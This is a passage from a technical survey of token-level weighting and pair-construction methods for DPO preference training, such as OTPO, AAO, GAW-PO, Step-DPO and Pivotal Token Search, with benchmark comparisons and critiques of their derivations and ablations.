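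Se-DPO's derivation also inverts the relation between a token's weight and its penalty. It defines credit as β/βₛ, so a token with more credit has a weaker penalty. But the formula for r(s, a) multiplies the log-ratio by βₛ, so a token with a larger weight in the loss has a stronger penalty. Huang and colleagues describe this relation correctly. Se-DPO's loss may still work well, but the derivation does not justify it.

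Taking weights from DPO is also circular, because the weights reinforce whatever scores DPO has already assigned. This helps if DPO correctly gave "18" a low score, but not if it spread its scores evenly or lowered "in total." instead. *T-REG* (Zhou et al.) tested both sources of token scores on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard. Plain DPO won 35.9 percent of comparisons, T-REG with DPO's token scores won 36.9 percent, and T-REG with scores from the two prompts won 40.3 percent.

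### Weights from attention

Huang and colleagues prompt the reference model to choose the better of the two answers, without giving it the preference label. The model outputs a single token, "A" or "B". The method then measures the attention from this token to each token of the two answers in the last layer, averaged over the layer's attention heads. It repeats this with the answers in the opposite order and averages the two results. Each token's weight is its share of the attention within its answer, multiplied by the answer's length.

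Models tend to attend heavily to the first token regardless of its content, so the method resets that token's weight to the average. The remaining weights can be very uneven. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the most heavily weighted token of a preferred answer received 9.2 percent of the total weight on average. The answers averaged 357 tokens, so a typical token would get about 0.3 percent under DPO.

Words that state a judgement, such as "Yes", "No" and "False", had some of the highest average weights. This weighting suits a question whose answer is one of these words, but in a long solution it could favour the conclusion over the step where the error occurred. Attention might work especially well on two nearly identical sums, where the model has little to compare except "17" and "18", but this is untested.

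### Weights for noisy labels

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, address a different problem, in which some pairs have the wrong label. They line up the two answers position by position and give both tokens at a position the same weight. To compute it, they rank all tokens in the training batch by probability. If F₊ and F₋ are the ranks of the preferred and rejected tokens, from 0 to 1, the weight is

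w = 1.5 · exp(−0.3 · (F₋ − F₊))

PORT's weight falls when the model finds the rejected token more likely than the preferred one. This may indicate a flipped label, but it may also mean that the label is right and the model is wrong. If the model favours "18" over the correct "17", PORT weakens the update that would correct the error.

All weights lie between 1.11 and 2.02, so part of the effect is the same as raising β. The method also pairs tokens by position, so if one answer has an extra word, it compares unrelated tokens from that point on.

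### What the weights do to a shared opening

Most of these methods weight a shared prefix token differently in the two answers, so its net weight is not zero. In the table, n is an answer's length, h is a token's share of attention, q is the token's credit before normalization, and q̄ is the average credit in the answer. Plus and minus signs mark the preferred and rejected answers.

| Method | Source of the token weight | Net weight on a shared prefix token |
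|---|---|---|
| TIS-DPO | two contrasting models | eˣ − e⁻ˣ |
| T-REG | two contrasting prompts | α(r̂₊ + r̂₋) |
| TGDPO | a finished DPO model | 2αr̂ |
| Se-DPO | the model during training | q(1/q̄₊ − 1/q̄₋) |
| Attention weights | a judging prompt | n₊h₊ − n₋h₋ |
| PORT | probabilities in the batch | 0 |

The first three methods raise a shared token's probability if its estimated reward is positive and lower it if the estimate is negative, so what the model learns about the opening is only as accurate as the estimate. In Se-DPO, the push on a shared token depends on what comes after the opening, because the later tokens change the average credit.

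### How much better than DPO?

The four methods in the next table trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with prompts from UltraFeedback. The model wrote five answers to each prompt, and a reward model (PairRM or ArmoRM) selected the best as the preferred answer and the worst as the rejected one. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a language model compares the trained model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. On MT-Bench, it rates answers from 1 to 10. Each entry is the method's result minus DPO's result in the same paper, in percentage points for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

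| Method | Reward model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REG | ArmoRM | +5.1 | +4.4 | not reported |
| TGDPO | PairRM | +2.2 | +3.9 | 0.0 |
| TGDPO | ArmoRM | +1.7 | +4.3 | −0.3 |
| Attention weights | PairRM | +13.6 | −1.9 | +0.5 |
| Se-DPO | PairRM | +5.5 | +12.2 | −0.6 |
| Se-DPO | ArmoRM | +9.8 | +7.1 | −1.3 |

The gains on these benchmarks don't show that the weights were on the right tokens. Se-DPO with ArmoRM labels scored 6.9 on MT-Bench, below the 7.9 of the model before preference training, even though it did much better than DPO on the other two. The judging model's preference for a certain style could produce this pattern. Se-DPO's answers were also longer than DPO's, although Zhao and colleagues report that most of the advantage remained after a correction for length.

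The comparisons have other weaknesses. The DPO and TGDPO results in *Se-DPO* are identical to those in *TGDPO*, which suggests that Zhao and colleagues copied them instead of rerunning the training. The attention method's results also vary with the starting model. Starting from a Llama 3 8B model with only supervised training, it beat DPO by 11.2 points on Arena-Hard but lost by 1.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length.

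The ablation in *Se-DPO* suggests that timing matters. Computing the credits once, after the initial phase, and then freezing them shrank the gains with PairRM labels to 0.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.8 on Arena-Hard. *TGDPO* reports that token weights also allow training to continue until the loss stops falling. With training that long, DPO's win rate on Arena-Hard dropped from 30.4 to 17.9 percent, while TGDPO's reached 34.3.

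TDPO has done worse in later comparisons than in its original paper. Zhou and colleagues tuned it on Llama 3 8B Instruct, and its two versions scored 29.1 and 34.0 percent on Arena-Hard, against 35.9 for DPO. Huang and colleagues also found that it did worse than DPO on both of their starting models.

### Safety and noisy labels

TIS-DPO reports the largest gains, measured on a different kind of test. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, and used the classifier Llama Guard to check answers to harmful requests. The share of safe answers was 74.4 percent with DPO and 96.7 percent with token weights from the two DPO runs. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, the share rose from 56.7 to 92.6 percent. Weights from opposite instructions brought almost no improvement.

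With all weights set to one, the share was 74.9 percent, so the weights seem responsible for the gain. Liu and colleagues also tried random weights, which lowered the share to 21 percent, but they drew these weights from between −0.5 and 1.5. If the draw was uniform, a quarter of the tokens had negative weights, and training pushed those tokens in the wrong direction. Shuffling the estimated weights among the tokens would have been a fairer test of whether their placement matters.

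The TIS-DPO paper also reports that the reward of preferred answers rises during training, whereas it falls under DPO. But the reward plotted for TIS-DPO is the weighted sum, which can rise while the answer's probability falls, so the result doesn't show that the weights prevent likelihood displacement.

Zhu and colleagues flipped 30 percent of the labels in AlpacaFarm. With Llama 2 7B, PORT had a win rate of 67.6 percent under a GPT judge, compared with 56.8 percent for DPO. The best method that filters or weights whole pairs reached 64.8 percent, and with Qwen3 4B it matched PORT. Much of PORT's robustness may therefore come from handling bad pairs, and less from choosing among tokens. The main comparisons include no other token-weighting method.

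### Would the weights help near-identical pairs?

Pairs made from the best and worst of five answers overlap somewhat, but none of these experiments separates its results by overlap. Jiang and colleagues come closer to the high-overlap case. They trained on pairs made by editing the rejected answer, and they set the weights by comparing the two texts. But even in the most similar sixth of their instruction-following data, the normalized edit distance averaged 0.45, far more than if the two answers differed by a single number.

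The formulas give a rough idea of how much each method can emphasize a decisive token. Suppose only one token in a 100-token answer decided the verdict, and the method finds it and gives every other token a weight of one. Under DPO, the decisive token has 1 percent of the total weight. T-REG can raise this to about 1.25 percent and TIS-DPO to 4.3 percent. The other 99 tokens keep nearly all of the weight, so if many of them come after the point where the answers differ, their combined effect can still exceed that of the decisive token.

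## Can the important tokens be found by comparing the two answers?

If two answers differ only in the tokens "17" and "18", the preference between them must depend on those tokens. But two methods from 2025 use this kind of comparison in opposite ways. OTPO gives more weight to tokens on which the answers agree, while AAO gives them less.

The disagreement matters only after the answers diverge, because tokens in the shared prefix cancel if they have the same weight in both answers, whatever that weight is. In the two answers that add 12 and 5, the disagreement is over how much "in total." should count compared with "17" and "18".

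### More weight where the answers agree

Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, introduced OTPO. Optimal transport is a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to move material from one arrangement to another. In OTPO, each token starts with one unit of weight. The cost of moving weight between token i of the preferred answer and token j of the rejected one is Mᵢⱼ, the distance between their hidden states in the model's last layer. The method looks for the amounts Γᵢⱼ that minimize

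Σ Γᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ + ε₁ Σ Γᵢⱼ log Γᵢⱼ + ε₂ [KL(row totals, 1) + KL(column totals, 1)]

The first term is the total transport cost. The second spreads each token's weight over several partners, and the third penalizes totals that differ from DPO's uniform weight of 1. Moving a token with no close counterpart has a high transport cost, so it moves less than a full unit. Each token's total is then rescaled to give its weight, so that the weights in each answer add up to the length of the shorter answer.

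The two sums have seven tokens each, so their average weight is 1. The opening has identical hidden states in both answers, but the states at "17" and "18" differ slightly. OTPO would therefore probably give "17" and "18" a little less than 1 and the opening a little more. The extra weight on the opening nearly cancels between the two answers, so the decisive tokens get a slightly weaker push than under DPO and nothing makes up for it. If the rejected answer had ten tokens, its average weight would be 0.7, and the opening would get a net upward push of about 0.3βc.

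Li, Huzhang and colleagues justify the scheme by analogy with majority voting. They argue that because an answer can be worded in many ways, the parts that appear in both versions are more likely to address the question. But shared content can't explain why one answer is better. In their example, both answers name Paris as the capital of France. "Paris" gets a weight of 1.24 in the preferred answer and 1.13 in the rejected one, while "guess", from the rejected answer's casual "That's Paris, I guess", gets only 0.70.

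When Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained on UltraFeedback, OTPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.1 percent under DPO to 53.4 percent. The 10.9 percent improvement in the paper's introduction is this same gain in relative terms. The raw win rate fell from 51.5 to 47.6 percent because the answers became shorter.

Most of the gain came from giving both answers the same total weight, not from choosing tokens. With equal totals and a uniform weight within each answer, the corrected win rate was 52.6 percent. Optimal transport added 0.8 points. When Li, Huzhang and colleagues kept the transport weights but let each answer's total equal its length, as in DPO, the win rate was 48.5 percent, only 0.4 points above DPO. Equal totals are useful because they correct a length bias, but they don't help when the two answers are the same length.

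### Less weight where they agree

In *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) call tokens ambiguous if they are identical or similar in the two answers. They argue that DPO pushes such a token's probability up in one answer and down in the other, so the gradients conflict and the model struggles to learn. This argument fits the shared suffix better than the shared prefix, where the gradients cancel and do no harm. Li, Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tracked these tokens' gradients during training.

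AAO looks up each token's input embedding, the vector that represents the token before the model takes any context into account. It then finds the most similar token anywhere in the other answer and rescales that similarity to a score S between 0 and 1. As printed, the formula rescales each token's similarities separately, which would give every token a score of 1. The accompanying text describes rescaling over all pairs of tokens, which makes more sense. A small network sets two thresholds, a and b, and the weights are

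| Similarity score | Kind of token | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| S above a | ambiguous | (1 − S)² |
| S between b and a | transitional | 1 |
| S below b | key | 1 + S |

In the two sums, every token except "17" and "18" has an exact copy in the other answer, so its score is 1 and its weight is 0. This completely removes the shared-suffix problem. The weights of "17" and "18" depend on how similar their embeddings are. If S is 0.5 and lies between the thresholds, they keep a weight of 1. If S is 0.8 and lies above a, their weight is 0.04, so AAO nearly ignores the only tokens that matter. Even among key tokens, weights rise with similarity, so a token with no similar token in the other answer gets less weight than one with a partial match.

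Dutulescu and colleagues point out another problem caused by ignoring context. Suppose the preferred answer is "12 plus 5 is 17" and the rejected one is "12 plus 5 is 12". The wrong result, "12", also appears in the preferred answer as one of the numbers being added, so AAO treats it as shared and doesn't penalize it.

Li, Yin and colleagues trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback. AAO beat DPO on Arena-Hard by 5.5 to 15 points, with the largest gain, from 26 to 41 percent, on the Llama base model. Random token weights scored slightly below DPO on three of the four models and slightly above it on the Mistral base model, so varying the weights isn't enough on its own.

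But AAO also adds two terms to the loss, one of which is −log π(y+). The paper introduces this term as a way to train the thresholds, but the thresholds don't appear in the printed formula. The term can only train the language model to imitate the preferred answer, which also raises the probability of the shared prefix. The control with random weights presumably lacked this term, so comparing against it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the token weights.

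The paper also credits AAO with reducing the squeezing effect. As evidence, it reports that DPO lowered the probability of the most likely token and raised those of other tokens, which is the reverse of the effect Ren and Sutherland described.

Neither paper compares OTPO with AAO. Dutulescu and colleagues later tested AAO with fixed thresholds on Olmo 3 7B. It averaged 40.5 percent over 11 benchmarks, compared with 41.0 percent for DPO.

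### Weighting the edits

A text comparison can also take position into account. DPO-BMC, by Jiang and colleagues, first has a language model correct the rejected answer, using the preferred one as a guide, and trains on the corrected version as the new preferred answer. It then finds the shortest series of edits that turns one answer into the other. Unchanged tokens keep a weight of 1. A changed token that has probability p under the current model gets

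w = 1 + min(1/p, δ)

The cap δ worked best at about 3, which gives changed tokens weights between 2 and 4. If the model gives "17" a probability of 0.5 and "18" a probability of 0.3, "17" gets a weight of 3 and "18" a weight of 4. In the pair where the wrong result is "12", DPO-BMC would give "12" extra weight because the preferred answer has "17" in its place.

For the preferred answer, dividing by p gives more weight to unlikely tokens, because the model still has the most to learn from them. For the rejected answer, Jiang and colleagues noticed that the model usually gives a low probability to the first token of a wrong passage and higher probabilities to the tokens that continue it. Dividing by p therefore puts most of the penalty where the mistake begins. This risks causing the squeezing effect, which arises when training pushes down tokens that are already unlikely.

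On the corrected pairs, the weights raised average accuracy over plain DPO from 63.4 to 65.1 percent on question answering and from 49.1 to 49.6 percent on mathematics. On the original pairs, whose answers differ much more, the weights added 1.2 points on question answering and 0.5 on mathematics. The gains are modest but fairly consistent, and they are easier to interpret than AAO's because the weights are the only change.

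Yuan and colleagues suggest letting the model learn which tokens to compare. In their Sparse Preference Optimization, each token has a mask m that is either 1 or 0. If ρ is the token's log-ratio to the reference model, the loss is

L = −log σ( Σ m₊ρ₊ − Σ m₋ρ₋ ) + η(Σ m₊ + Σ m₋)

Each token the mask keeps carries a penalty of η, so a token is worth keeping only if it adds enough to the margin. In the earlier numerical example, one training step added 2.00 to the margin at the differing token and 0.18 at each suffix token. With a well-chosen η, the mask would keep "17" and "18" and drop "in total." Since a gradient can't pass through a choice between 0 and 1, Yuan and colleagues propose approximating the mask with a steep sigmoid.

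They offer this as a possible design. One weakness is that the mask favours tokens that enlarge the margin, whether or not they explain the preference. It could even learn to mask out tokens in the preferred answer that have lost probability, because removing their negative log-ratios makes the margin look larger.

### A test on edited answers

In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested OTPO against their own method, which gives less weight to tokens that the two answers share. The task was to stop a model from going along with a child's mistakes in simulated autism therapy. They made 912 training pairs by asking a language model to rewrite one answer with as few changes as possible. TD-DPO finds the longest passage that the two answers share, then repeats the search in what remains. It gives changed tokens a weight of 2 and shared tokens a weight of 0.5, but only in the rejected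 answer.

With GPT-4.1 as the judge, TD-DPO avoided the fault in 88 to 92 percent of test cases across three base models, compared with 79 to 87 percent for DPO and 79 to 90 percent for OTPO. A second judge put OTPO slightly ahead on one of the models. These results favour giving shared tokens less weight, though the task is narrow and the paired training answers were on average only 37 percent similar by edit distance.

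Lai and colleagues also found a likely case of damage to a shared suffix. Both answers in a pair normally finish with the same end marker, which comes after the tokens that differ. DPO made the model less likely to stop where the reference answer ended, and its answers grew from an average of 9.5 tokens after supervised training to 17.8, with more repetition. Under TD-DPO, answers averaged 7.8 tokens.

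Because TD-DPO changes only the rejected answer's weights, a shared prefix token gets a net upward push of 0.5βc. This push may be part of why the method works. Lai and colleagues report that weighting only the rejected answer gave a better balance between avoiding the fault and keeping other skills than weighting both answers. Lowering the shared weight almost to zero made the results worse.

### Comparing gradients

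GAW-PO, which Dutulescu and colleagues published in October 2026, compares the effects of tokens on the model instead of the tokens themselves. If pushing down a rejected token would also push down the preferred answer, the method reduces that token's penalty. It computes all the weights before training:

1. For each preferred answer, add up the gradients of its tokens' log-probabilities, after dividing each by 2(1 − p), the size of that token's push on the logits. Call the result g_pair.
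2. Average these sums over the whole dataset to get g_all.
3. For each token t of a rejected answer, compute the gradient gₜ of its log-probability and take its inner product with g_pair and with g_all.
4. Keep the larger of the two as the token's score, sₜ.
5. Divide the score by the largest absolute score in the same rejected answer, and set wₜ = σ(−sₜ / max |s|).

Dividing in the first step keeps surprising tokens from dominating the comparison. In the first invented example, "17" gets as much influence as "in", even though the push from "in" was four times as large. The fourth step takes the larger score, which protects a rejected token if it resembles either its own pair's preferred answer or preferred answers in general. The larger score came from the pair's own direction for 79 percent of tokens.

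Measuring the gradients over all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model is impractical, so Dutulescu and colleagues freeze the model and measure them in a small add-on of about 160 million parameters. They compute the inner products for all tokens of an answer in a single pass, without storing the separate gradients. Computing the weights for the whole dataset took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for one training run.

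The division in the last step puts every score between −1 and 1, so the weights lie between σ(−1) ≈ 0.27 and σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Even the most objectionable token gets less than three quarters of its DPO penalty. Tokens in the preferred answer keep a weight of 1, so each shared prefix token gets a net upward push between 0.27βc and 0.73βc.

In the running example, "18" and "17" compete for probability in the same context, so the gradient of "18" probably points against that of the preferred answer. This would give "18" a weight near 0.73. The gradient of "in" after "18" resembles that of "in" after "17", so its weight could be as low as 0.27. The model assigns the final full stop a probability close to 1, so its gradient is tiny, its score is near zero and its weight is near 0.5.

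Unlike AAO, GAW-PO can give the same word different weights in different places. In one of the paper's examples, a rejected answer wrongly calls two oxides basic and then adds "acidic" in brackets. The token "acid" gets a low weight where it is correct and a high one where it is wrong. The examples also show larger weights at the start of a mistake than on the tokens that complete it, much like the pattern Jiang and colleagues aim for. Three examples are too few to show how often the weights are right.

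### Better aim or a weaker penalty?

Dutulescu and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B on about 209,000 preference pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, programming and general knowledge. GAW-PO averaged 41.99 percent, which was 0.97 points above DPO and 0.65 above TIS-DPO, the next-best method. It scored highest on eight benchmarks. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, it scored 29.8 percent, below both DPO (33.3) and the model before preference training (31.5).

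The comparison isn't quite fair, because GAW-PO used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and DPO used 2 × 10⁻⁶. In a separate experiment, both methods used the higher rate while β varied from 0.2 to 0.002. They performed similarly at large values of β, including 0.1, the value used in the main comparison. Much of the 0.97-point gain may therefore come from the learning rate.

The methods differ clearly when β is small, which lets the model move further from its reference. DPO did best at a β of about 0.02, and at 0.002 it lost almost all its ability on the benchmarks. GAW-PO kept improving as β fell and reached 47.82 percent at 0.002, higher than DPO at any β tested. This is the best evidence for the method, but it doesn't by itself show that the weights are on the right tokens. GAW-PO also roughly halves the total penalty on rejected answers, which could be enough to prevent the collapse.

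The paper's appendix tests this possibility with two controls at β = 0.002. One gives every rejected token the same weight, 0.489, which is the average of the GAW-PO weights. This is the same loss as DPO-Shift with f = 0.489. The other control draws each weight at random between 0 and 1.

| Rejected-token weights | Average over 11 benchmarks | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | HumanEval+ (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
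| From gradients | 47.8 | 16.8 | 75.4 |
| Uniform | 45.7 | 17.1 | 62.4 |
| Random | 44.5 | 16.7 | 53.9 |

So a weaker penalty is enough to avoid the collapse, and choosing tokens adds about two points on average. Choosing tokens made no clear difference in mathematics. GAW-PO's score on AIME 2024 rose from 7.4 percent at β = 0.1 to 16.8 percent at β = 0.002, but uniform weights did just as well.

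The earlier calculation for a single training step shows why a uniform reduction can help so much. With the same probabilities, and with the rest of the probability at the differing position spread over many tokens, the preferred answer's log-probability changes as follows, leaving out the common factor and any change in the prefix:

| Method | Differing token | Each suffix token | Suffix tokens needed to outweigh the gain |
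|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.80 | −0.060 | 14 |
| DPO-BMC, weights 3 and 4 on "17" and "18" | +2.86 | −0.060 | 48 |
| Uniform weight of 0.489 on the rejected answer | +0.56 | −0.019 | 30 |
| GAW-PO, with 0.73 on "18" and 0.27 on the suffix | +0.68 | −0.0015 | about 450 |

The uniform weight removes about two thirds of the loss at each suffix token without identifying any of those tokens. GAW-PO removes nearly all of the loss, but only if every suffix token gets the lowest possible weight. DPO-BMC leaves the suffix losses unchanged and offsets them with a larger gain at "17".

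More than half of the two-point advantage over uniform weights also comes from one benchmark, HumanEval+, where the score is sensitive to small changes in the method. When Dutulescu and colleagues replaced the dataset's average direction with two directions, the score fell to 63.0 percent, close to the result with uniform weights. With four or eight directions, it returned to about 75.6 percent. The drop is odd if the programming gain comes from identifying important tokens more accurately, because two directions give more detailed information about preferred answers than one.

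The random control doesn't settle whether it matters which tokens get which weights, because the random weights vary much more widely than GAW-PO's and may do harm simply by adding noise. The paper reports no test with shuffled weights. Shuffling the GAW-PO weights within each rejected answer would keep their average and spread and change only their assignment to tokens.

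## Can training pairs be built so that only the decisive part differs?

Developers can build pairs that contain little besides the decisive part, instead of weighting tokens. They move the shared opening into the prompt and compare only what follows. For the two sums, the prompt becomes "What is 12 plus 5? The sum is", the preferred continuation is "17", and the rejected one is "18".

As shown earlier, moving the shared opening of an existing pair into the prompt changes nothing, because a shared prefix already cancels out of the standard DPO loss. Any gain must come from choosing where the answers branch and where they stop.

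Ending both answers after the number removes the shared suffix. In the earlier calculation, the 14 suffix tokens accounted for more than half of the growth in the margin and made the preferred answer as a whole less likely. Without them, the margin can grow only at the number, and the loss includes no term for "in total."

The cut also makes the training signal last longer. Suppose a full pair has reached a margin of 40, and 10 of that comes from the number. With β at 0.1, the factor c has dropped to 0.02, and training on the pair has almost stopped. The shortened pair has a margin of only 10, so its c is still 0.27.

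The point where two answers diverge determines which choice the model learns about. Two solutions sampled separately often differ in phrasing within a few words, and every token after that has a different context. If both answers continue from the same partial solution, the context stays identical up to the choice that matters.

### Branching at the first wrong step

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, applied this idea to mathematics. They built their pairs in three stages:

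1. The model solves problems with known answers in numbered steps. The researchers keep the solutions that end in a wrong answer.
2. A person or GPT-4 checks each of these solutions step by step until the first error. The faulty step becomes the rejected continuation.
3. The model continues several times from the correct steps before the error. The first step of a continuation that reaches the right answer becomes the preferred one.

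A wrong step can still lead to a right answer, so the preferred steps may need checking too.

In one of the paper's examples, the problem is to find the smallest positive x such that x + 4609 and 2104 leave the same remainder when divided by 12. Three correct steps reduce the problem to −2505. The rejected fourth step adds 12 × 210 to −2505 and gets 30 instead of 15. The preferred fourth step divides −2505 by 12 and gets a remainder of 3, the correct answer.

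Adding a multiple of 12 was a sound method, and only the "30" was wrong. Branching at a step reduces the credit assignment problem, but the loss still weights all tokens within the step equally, so this pair also teaches the model to prefer division to a method that would have worked.

The full dataset had about 10,000 pairs. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Step-DPO raised the accuracy of a supervised Qwen2 model with 72 billion parameters from 61.7 to 64.7 percent. A separate comparison with DPO used 5,000 pairs:

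| Model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 |

The test set has 5,000 problems, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.7 points. The 0.8-point advantage over DPO on the small model is therefore weak evidence, and the 1.6-point advantage on the large model is somewhat stronger.

Lai, Tian and colleagues explain the advantage by saying that DPO rejects the correct steps before the error along with the error itself. This can happen when the two solutions were sampled separately, because the correct steps in the rejected solution are then worded differently from those in the preferred one. If both solutions contain those steps word for word, the gradient that raises the steps' probability cancels the one that lowers it.

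It also matters who writes the preferred step. The small model reached 55.1 percent when GPT-4 corrected the faulty steps, compared with 55.8 percent with its own continuations. According to the paper, GPT-4's text is hard to learn because it is improbable under the model. Another model's style probably also adds many differences unrelated to the error.

Locating the errors takes the most effort. The judge doesn't have to write corrections, but it must read every wrong solution up to the first mistake and be good enough to recognize it. Dutulescu and colleagues point out that the method also has to sample new continuations from that point.

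### Finding the step without a judge

Later methods replace the GPT-4 judge with more sampling. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) builds Step-DPO pairs with a process reward model, which scores individual steps. The researchers trained it on 3,600 solutions and labeled each step by whether eight or more completions sampled from that point agreed with a correct final answer. However, this label measures whether the model can still succeed, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is right.

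The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes other ways to find the branching point. Tree search explores many continuations and pairs steps that have high estimated values with steps that have low ones. CausalFlow, a method for agents that carry out long tasks, finds the step that caused a failure by changing individual steps of the failed attempt, then pairs that step with a corrected version.

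According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), Step-Controlled DPO generates errors starting from steps chosen in advance, so nobody has to look for them. The drawback may be that these errors differ from the ones a model makes by itself.

Some researchers object to concentrating on the first error. *CPL* (2024) accepts that pairs built around it may be more accurate, but argues that they explore too little of the space of possible solutions. *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) criticizes Step-DPO for ignoring all the other steps, and uses rewards for the whole chain instead.

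### Branching at a single token

Pivotal Token Search narrows the comparison to one token. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was used to train phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. The method estimates the probability that the model will reach a correct answer from any point in a solution by sampling many completions from that point and counting how many are correct. A token is pivotal if it changes this probability by more than a set threshold.

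If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a token's advantage under the current model is the change it makes in the probability of success. The method measures this advantage by sampling, while DPO's token scores can at best approximate it. Suppose the model writes "17" after "The sum is" 80 percent of the time and a wrong number otherwise. Its chance of success is 0.8 before the number, 1 after "17" and 0 after a wrong number such as "18", so "17" has an advantage of +0.2 and "18" has an advantage of −0.8. The tokens "in" and "total" have an advantage of 0.

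The search goes as follows:

1. Take a question and a complete solution, and estimate the chance of success at the start and at the end.
2. If the two values differ by less than the threshold, discard the segment.
3. Otherwise split the segment in two, estimate the chance of success at the split, and repeat from step 2 on each part.
4. When a segment that passes the test contains only one token, keep that token as pivotal.
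5. Use the question and all the text before the pivotal token as a new prompt. Pair a token that raises the chance of success with one that lowers it.

Both tokens of a pair can come from completions that the search has already sampled. The search can miss pivotal tokens when the chance of success rises and then falls back within a segment, because the chance is then the same at both ends. The search finds all of them if the chance moves almost entirely in one direction.

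In the report's worked example, GPT-4o solves a MATH problem that it initially has a 0.31 chance of getting right. The researchers estimated the chance of success after every token from 529 completions. Writing "negative" made success likely, and a later token, "(a)", made it uncertain again. The model had given "negative" a probability of 0.31 (coincidentally the same as the initial chance of success) and "(a)" only 0.12.

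If this solution were the preferred answer in an ordinary DPO pair, both tokens would have the same coefficient. The push on the logits for a preferred token has size 2(1 − p), which is 1.38 for "negative" and 1.76 for "(a)", so the harmful "(a)" would get the stronger push. Many other tokens in the solution were even less probable than "negative" but not pivotal, and their gradients would further dilute the signal from "negative".

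### Pivotal tokens are often not mistakes

A token can be pivotal without being an error. In one of the phi-4 examples, the model can solve an equation by cross-multiplying or by multiplying both sides by each denominator in turn. Both methods are valid, but the model succeeds more often when it cross-multiplies. In a physics example, the better continuation after "Given" begins "the vibrational frequency" and the worse one begins "that the potential interactions", though neither is an error.

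Step-DPO chooses pairs based on whether a step is correct, whereas Pivotal Token Search chooses them based on whether a particular model tends to succeed after a token. Abdin and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it trains phi-4 to use the approaches at which it is stronger. But it also makes the pairs specific to one model at one stage of training. Once the model is equally good at both approaches in a pair, neither is the better choice, but training on the pair would still make one valid approach less likely.

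### What the one-token pairs achieved

The researchers kept only questions on which the model's chance of success was between 0.2 and 0.8, because very easy and very hard questions rarely contain pivotal tokens. For example, a correct solution to an easy question might raise the chance of success by only 0.05, from 0.95 to 1, so a search with a threshold of 0.2 would stop immediately.

The resulting round of DPO used about 250,000 pairs. Roughly 133,000 came from multiple-choice questions, 77,000 from mathematics and 38,000 from programming, with another 3,000 for safety and for questions the model couldn't answer. A second round used about 840,000 pairs of whole answers from phi-4 and two GPT-4 models, with GPT-4o as the judge. The report compares the two rounds separately and together:

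| Benchmark | Before DPO | One-token pairs | Whole-answer pairs | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 77.9 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 82.8 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

On MATH, the one-token pairs account for nearly all the improvement. They also raised the Arena-Hard score by almost ten points, which is surprising because each pair compares just two tokens and the pairs come mostly from questions with checkable answers. Each kind of pair made the model worse at following precise instructions.

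These numbers show that one-token pairs can work well, but not that they work better than whole answers to the same questions. The two rounds differ in their prompts, their size and the models that wrote the answers. A fair test would train one model on the pivotal tokens from the search's solutions and another on the same solutions in full.

The method needs an automatic way to check answers, such as a known result or a set of program tests, so it doesn't apply directly to an essay or a tactful reply. It also needs a lot of sampling. Finding one pivotal token in a 512-token solution takes nine splits, which require about ten estimates instead of more than 500. At 100 completions per estimate, that's still around 1,000 completions. Using fewer makes the search unreliable. With 25 completions per estimate and a chance of success near one half, the difference between two estimates has a standard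 error of 0.14, so some tokens would pass a threshold of 0.2 by luck.

One-token pairs have no suffix that could interfere with training, but likelihood displacement can still affect them. For example, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can move probability to a third token. Training on a pivotal pair might then make the bad token less likely without making the good one more likely. Comparing the good token's probability before and after training would show whether this happened.

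*Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots* (2025) tries to achieve a similar focus with longer answers. It assumes that correct solutions pass through the same decisive points, writes a short solution that keeps those points, and uses standard DPO to train the model to prefer it. The paper argues that the update raises probabilities exactly where the short solution differs from the alternatives. The shared prefix indeed gets no direct update, but identical text after the first difference does. Shortening the solution reduces the amount of such text.

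### Keeping only the beginning

It takes less work to cut answers off without looking for the decisive point. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) kept the first half or less of each answer in several preference datasets. Their example compares two answers to whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Each answer gives its conclusion before its reasoning, so the opening words settle which answer is better.

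They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on shortened pairs and measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The win rate was 21.5 percent before training and 24.9 percent after training on full answers. Training on the first 50 percent of each answer gave 25.2 percent, the first 40 percent gave 24.9, and the first 33 percent gave 23.5. With only the first quarter, the win rate was 21.1 percent, slightly below where it started.

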